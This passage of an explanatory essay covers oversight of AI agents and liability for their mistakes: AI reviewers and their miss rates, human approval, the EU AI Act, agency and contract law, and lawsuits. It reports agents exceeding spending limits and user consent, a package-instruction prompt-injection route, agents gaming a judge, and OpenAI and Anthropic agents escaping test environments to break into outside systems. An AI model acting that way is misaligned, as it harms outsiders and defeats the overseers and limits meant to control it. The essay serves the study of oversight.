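Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file to fix a problem. Having a lead without a safety document gave uneven results with two models, but having both a lead and a safety document written for the team by the project manager closed the gap with all five. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made their individual choices more cautious.

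The results were less clear in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points. The lead and document together only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between two goals.

Even so, it gives companies a good reason to make one agent responsible for checking the final result, with the authority to fix it. They should probably do the same with people. If two managers must both approve a payment, each may assume the other has checked the account number.

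### Can another AI system do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can check 2,000 actions as quickly as the agents take them. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and this rate didn't depend on how long the session had lasted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which ordinary rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. A language model reviewer then gave a quick yes-or-no judgement on the remaining actions, and anything it flagged got a slower second check. The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person had to take over.

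The second check reduced the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the missed cases, the reviewer usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

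Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, reducing the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer switched on, though these were only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Willison describes an attack that might still work, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking program that steals data.

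A second AI system adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

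This matters most when a company treats agreement between models as confirmation. If a purchasing agent and its reviewer both misread 03-07-2026 as 7 March instead of 3 July, the reviewer's agreement makes the mistake look safer. The 60% figure comes from test questions, though, and doesn't measure how often an AI reviewer will approve another model's harmful action. Reid and colleagues add that AI judges can favour their own text, and that training an agent to satisfy a judge can teach it to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

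Using a model from another company may help a little, but giving the reviewer different evidence should help more. For the coffee order, the reviewer could see Tom's original request and the total the roaster is about to charge, but not the purchasing agent's interpretation of the date or quantity.

People don't necessarily catch an AI reviewer's mistakes. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the AI reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviewed only a few difficult cases might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

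### Should a person approve every consequential decision?

The best argument for requiring a person is that they can know things that aren't in the agent's instructions. Tom may know that a café is about to close, or that a supplier treated his staff badly last year. He can also decide that an order is a bad idea even though it satisfies every rule. When a decision affects someone else, such as whether Ruth gets her pension, that person may reasonably want a human to consider it and be able to change it.

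Correlated errors are another reason, because a person who looks at the evidence independently may notice a mistake that similar models all miss.

The argument against requiring a person's approval is that it can become a formality. The agent prepares the decision, chooses the information on the screen and recommends an answer, and the person has 11 seconds to click a button. This can be worse than no approval, because other people relax their own checks when they believe someone has reviewed the decision. The reviewer may also get the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of catching.

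Supporters can reply that this is a case only against bad review. They are right that an approval is a real check when the reviewer has three minutes, independent information and the power to refuse. But a company can afford this kind of review only if it keeps the number of consequential decisions small. A company that labels 2,000 decisions a day as consequential has to hire 17 reviewers, let its agents do less, or accept that most of the approvals aren't real checks.

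A person should approve decisions that are serious, hard to reverse and slow enough to allow proper thought. The company should test this approval by planting errors and checking that approvers catch them. If the approval doesn't work and the company can't fix it, the company should lower the agent's limits instead of keeping the approval for appearances. For fast decisions, software should enforce limits and people should review the pattern of decisions afterwards. Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, it recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

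### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, human oversight will be a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives two starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Ranking job applicants, assessing people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
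| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed these rules in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on whether it is an agent. Tom's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, even with a $20,000 budget, but an agent that ranks job applicants for one of his cafés probably is.

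Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. An AI reviewer can support these people but can't replace them.

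Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

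The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not change much when someone has hundreds of requests to approve. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias. A provider can explain the risk in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer gets. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

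Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily determine this. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers took a course, but neither shows that the overseers would notice a mistake. Testing them with deliberately planted errors would give better evidence. However, the Act sets no pass mark, so a company whose reviewers catch 70% of the errors can't yet know whether that is enough.

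## Who is bound and who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Even good reviewers miss some mistakes, and then somebody has to bear the loss. Tom's agent agreed to buy espresso machines for $14,000, half an hour after he cut its limit to $10,000. If the supplier insists on the deal, a court has to decide whether the café chain owes the money. If the chain does owe it, it will want to know whether it can recover any of its loss from the companies that built or ran the agent.

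### Actual and apparent authority

The law already has rules for people who exceed their instructions. Suppose Tom had sent an employee, Leo, to buy the machines, and told him in private to spend no more than $10,000.

Leo's actual authority is what the café chain has told him he may do, directly or by implication. It stops at $10,000. His apparent authority is what the supplier could reasonably believe he was allowed to do, based on what the chain said or did. If the chain made Leo its purchasing manager and paid for his last two orders of $15,000, the supplier has good reason to think he can spend $14,000. The deal then binds the chain, even though Leo broke his instructions.

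The supplier's belief in Leo's authority has to come from the chain's conduct, because Leo can't give himself authority by claiming to have it. Likewise, a supplier shouldn't rely on an AI agent's message that it may spend $14,000, but can rely on a mandate that Tom signed.

Even if the deal didn't bind the chain at first, the chain would adopt it by keeping the machines after learning what Leo had done. If the chain isn't bound by the deal, the supplier can usually claim its losses from Leo, because he implied that he had authority he didn't have.

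### Why software isn't an agent in law

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because a legal agent agrees to act for someone, owes them duties and can be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Unlike with Leo, the supplier can't recover anything from the software, which gives a court one more reason to hold the café chain to the deal.

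US law on electronic transactions reaches a similar result by treating the software's actions as its user's. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), issued in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA's official comments describe an "electronic agent" as a tool, and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

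Section 14 of UETA applies this to contracts. The West Virginia Code's version, *Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form one with a person. A third rule, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. So Tom can't get out of the $14,000 deal merely because nobody at the café chain read it.

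UETA's drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. But they foresaw that programs might one day learn and write their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

Treating an agent as a tool can be harsher on its user than treating it as an employee. An employee can exceed their authority, but on the simplest version of the tool theory, everything the software sends counts as the user's own act. If Tom's agent offered $14 million for the machines, the chain would have to rely on the law of mistake to get out of the deal. That law generally stops a party from taking advantage of an error it knew about. In 2023, for example, a customer got a Californian car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, a deal no reasonable buyer would believe the dealership wanted to make.

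UETA also lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This would help Tom if he typed the wrong quantity into a supplier's website and acted promptly, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes made by his own agent.

### When an agent does something unexpected

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, but it deals with AI more directly than UETA does. It covers systems that don't always give the same output for the same input.

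UNCITRAL (2025) published the model law with a guide that explains each article. Under Article 7, two companies can agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if another company runs the system. A court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to the user if the result was unexpected.

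Article 8, which countries can leave out, says when a surprise lets the user off. The other party can't rely on the action if both of these are true:

1. The user couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If the supplier had no way of knowing about Tom's limit, the second condition fails and the supplier can hold the café chain to the deal. Apparent authority gives much the same result. The first condition could become harder to meet as people learn more about agents, because a company that knows its agent sometimes ignores limits can hardly say it couldn't have expected the agent to do so.

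Courts may also struggle to decide what a company "knew" when its software did the negotiating. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake that would cancel the trades, and held the exchange liable for reversing them. This approach suited a program that followed fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model because nobody wrote down how the model should respond to a particular offer. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on this but decided to leave it to judges.

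### The $14,000 deal

Whether the deal binds the café chain depends largely on what the supplier knew about the limit and how easily it could have checked. Here is how general principles would probably apply:

| What the supplier could find out | Is it reasonable to believe the agent can spend $14,000? | Does the deal bind the café chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a limit, but the chain has paid for similar orders before | Yes | Probably |
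| The mandate states a limit of $10,000 | No | Probably not |
| The mandate tells suppliers to check a status service, which shows $10,000, but the supplier doesn't look | Hardly | Probably not |
| The supplier checks at 10:59, but the service still shows the old limit of $20,000 | Yes | Probably |
| The supplier relies on a status copy from 10:15, and the companies have agreed that copies are good for an hour | Yes | Probably |

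In the first case, Tom's private limit protects the chain only if software enforces it. In the third, the limit works even though the agent ignored it, because the chain gave the supplier an easy way to find out about it. The last two cases depend on who should bear the risk of a delay. Tom chose the status service and agreed to hour-old copies, so it seems fair for the chain to bear that risk.

Economics supports this. Suppose one order in 5,000 exceeds a private limit, by $4,000 on average. The expected overspend is then 80 cents per order. A supplier that can check the limit automatically for one cent should do so. If checking means spending $10 of staff time phoning Tom, the chain can control its own agent more cheaply.

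Better infrastructure can therefore change the legal result without any change in the law. A supplier that doesn't look for a status service is behaving normally when few buyers offer one, but looks careless once most buyers do.

If the deal binds the chain, the chain may lose less than $14,000. Suppose it refuses the machines and the supplier resells them for $12,500. The supplier's basic claim is for the $1,500 difference, plus any extra costs. If the chain isn't bound, the supplier bears that loss.

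### What Air Canada's chatbot told a customer

A company can also owe money for what its software tells people, even if the software makes no agreement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this.

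In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

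The tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. A business that ignores a status service it has been told to use would find it harder to argue that its reliance was reasonable.

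The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that can take bookings, because the company has given it more power.

Courts have since considered whether the company behind the software can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge ruled in 2024 that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, could count as an agent of the employers that used it. The possible agent was the company, which can be sued and can pay, rather than its software. In May 2025 the judge let age-discrimination claims go forward on behalf of a much larger group. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping assistant as the user's tool under hacking law.

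### Who should bear the loss

Suppose the café chain has paid the supplier $1,500. A software company provides Tom's agent and controls its settings, so it is the deploying organisation. The agent uses another company's language model, found the supplier on a marketplace and would have paid by card. Each of these companies could have done something to prevent the mistake:

| Who could pay | Why they should | Why they shouldn't |
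|---|---|---|
| The user | Chose to delegate, wrote the instructions and gains from any savings | Can't inspect the agent, and may be unable to afford a large loss |
| The deploying organisation | Controls the agent's tools and limits, and sees failures across all its customers | The user may have given it a bad instruction |
| The model developer | Can fix a weakness for everyone who uses the model | Doesn't control the tools or limits that others add |
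| The platform | Can require checks from both buyers and sellers | Didn't make the decision, and may respond by banning agents |
| The payment network | Can help reverse payments and spread losses over many customers | Sees the payment but usually not the instruction |

The chain, not the supplier, should bear the loss at first, but the chain should then be able to recover it from whoever's control failed. If Tom cut the limit in the agent's app and the app didn't apply the change, the software company should pay. If he only wrote the new limit in his diary, the chain should bear the loss itself. The model developer is least responsible for this mistake, because ordinary software should have blocked the order whatever the model proposed. The developer would bear more responsibility if it had sold the model as safe for unsupervised payments despite knowing it wasn't.

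Contracts often produce a different result. If the chain pays $50 a month for the agent and the contract limits claims to three months' fees, it can recover only $150 of its $1,500. A large company may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a consumer usually can't. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) advises buyers to settle who is liable for unauthorised actions before signing. The European Law Institute is preparing standard terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) set out a working draft in May, which the institute hadn't yet approved.

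Card rules give consumers some protection, but they were written mainly to deal with theft. US federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. That limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. If a shopper lets an agent use a card and tells it not to buy a shirt, but it buys one anyway, the bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority. A court would also have to decide how a rule about a "person" using a card applies to a program. If the bank does reverse the payment, the loss may fall on the merchant, even though the merchant did nothing wrong.

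In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the law behind it, AB 316. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* links the rule to a 1979 IBM maxim that a computer can't be held accountable, so the people who built, changed or deployed it must be.

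Not every such defendant has to pay. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more to blame. If the software company and the model developer were both at fault, a court could divide the loss between them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a product has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have to write these rules into their own laws.

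Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide security updates. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's agent. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a business.

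It can be very hard for a customer to prove that an AI system is defective, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the system was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the customer shows that this is likely.

However, the directive won't help with most of the mistakes described so far. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. If a defective agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. Tom's café chain can't claim because it is a company, and Ruth can't claim for a missing $1,400 pension payment because it is a purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue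 over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Ruth would have to rely on her contract, national law or the rules for pension funds and banks.

### Records that can settle a dispute

To decide who pays, a court needs to know what each side could see at the time. Neither the café chain nor the supplier has a complete record:

| Time | Café chain's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
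| 9:00 | Agent finds a limit of $20,000 | |
| 10:15 | | Status service returns $20,000 |
| 10:30 | Tom cuts the limit to $10,000 | |
| 11:00 | Agent agrees to pay $14,000 | Supplier receives the agreement and sends a receipt |

Both logs should use the same identifiers for the transaction, the mandate and the agent, so that an investigator can match their entries. Otherwise the investigator would have to match them by time and amount, and could confuse two similar orders that the agent had in progress. Each company should sign its own entries and a receipt for the other's messages, so that neither can later deny receiving them.

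The logs also need protection against changes. One method is to link the entries with hashes. If *h*<sub>n</sub> is the hash stored with entry number *n*, the software computes

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> ∥ entry<sub>n</sub>),

where H is a hash function such as SHA256. If someone changes entry 20, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The company that keeps the log could still rewrite the entries and recompute all the hashes. Suppose the café chain regrets the purchase and inserts a false entry showing that Tom cut the limit at 10:30. The chain has the signing key, so the false entry would carry a valid signature. To make such changes detectable, the chain could send its latest hash to the supplier or an independent timestamping service every ten minutes. The recomputed hash wouldn't match the one sent at 10:40.

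A signature doesn't prove that the logged events happened or that the log is complete, since the company could have left something out. Comparing the two companies' logs may reveal a missing message between them, but not a missing conversation within one company. The time in an entry can also be wrong if the clock is unreliable or someone set it to the wrong time.

A log can't easily show why an agent acted. Investigators should have the model version, the instructions, everything the agent read and the tool calls it made. Even then, rerunning the agent may produce a different result. The agent's explanation can help, but it may not describe what led to the decision.

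Flanagan writes that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, because someone has to establish which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. In November, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force discussed this in a "birds of a feather" session, which the organisation holds before deciding whether to form a working group. The session was called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. Two existing groups are working on delegated permissions and on identities for software. So companies that need joint records now have to agree on a format themselves.

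Their contract should also cover who can see the logs and how long each side must keep them. National Law Review recommends this, and predicts that lawyers will cite NIST's voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. That could be uncomfortable for many companies, since only 14.4% of organisations in a survey it cites, by the software company Gravitee, reported that their agents go live with full security approval.

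### When the victim never agreed to anything

Authority and contracts settle disputes between parties that chose to deal with each other. An agent can also harm an outsider, who has no agreement to rely on and no access to the agent's logs.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. KQED wrote that the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

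If employees had done this, OpenAI could be liable for wrongs they committed in the course of their work, even if it had forbidden them. An AI agent isn't an employee, so a victim would need to show that the company itself did something wrong, and could argue that it was careless to run the test without better isolation and monitoring. The law could instead make the company pay whether or not it was careless, as it does for some unusually dangerous activities. This would give companies a strong reason to test safely and spare victims from investigating a company's internal systems, but it could discourage tests that find dangerous abilities before a model's release. I think the case for this rule is strongest when a company deliberately tests agents on attacks, because outsiders have no choice about the risk.

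Hugging Face could at least learn whose agents had attacked it. But if a prompt injection passes through ten companies before an agent deletes an outsider's files, each company may have behaved reasonably, and the outsider might have to sue all ten to find out what happened. Insurance or a shared compensation fund could pay the outsider first and leave the companies to divide the cost, but somebody would have to set up such a scheme.

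### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), was the first to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it relies on AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

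AB 316 may not be enough for LASST to win. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system or causes access to it without permission, so LASST still has to show that OpenAI had the necessary knowledge, even if OpenAI can't blame its agents' autonomy. AB 316 also may not cover this case, because it applies to harm that an AI system allegedly caused "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

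California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a broader case on 16 November. Xinhua reports that the case relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share. Hugging Face therefore does not need to bring the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

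Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This matters because AB 316 still lets a defendant argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

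California, which still has to prove its case, is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court found 1,000 violations by each, the total penalty could reach $5 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders the state wants could matter more, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged violations.

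Other states are investigating too. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General says a coalition of states sees OpenAI's failure to make sure its products are safe as an imminent risk.

The European Commission's planned investigation also covers Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions. The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the AI Act.

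The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act, but people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. For the organisations whose systems were attacked, it makes little difference whether the agents were part of a product or an experiment. A fine wouldn't compensate them, so they would still need to bring their own claims to recover their losses.
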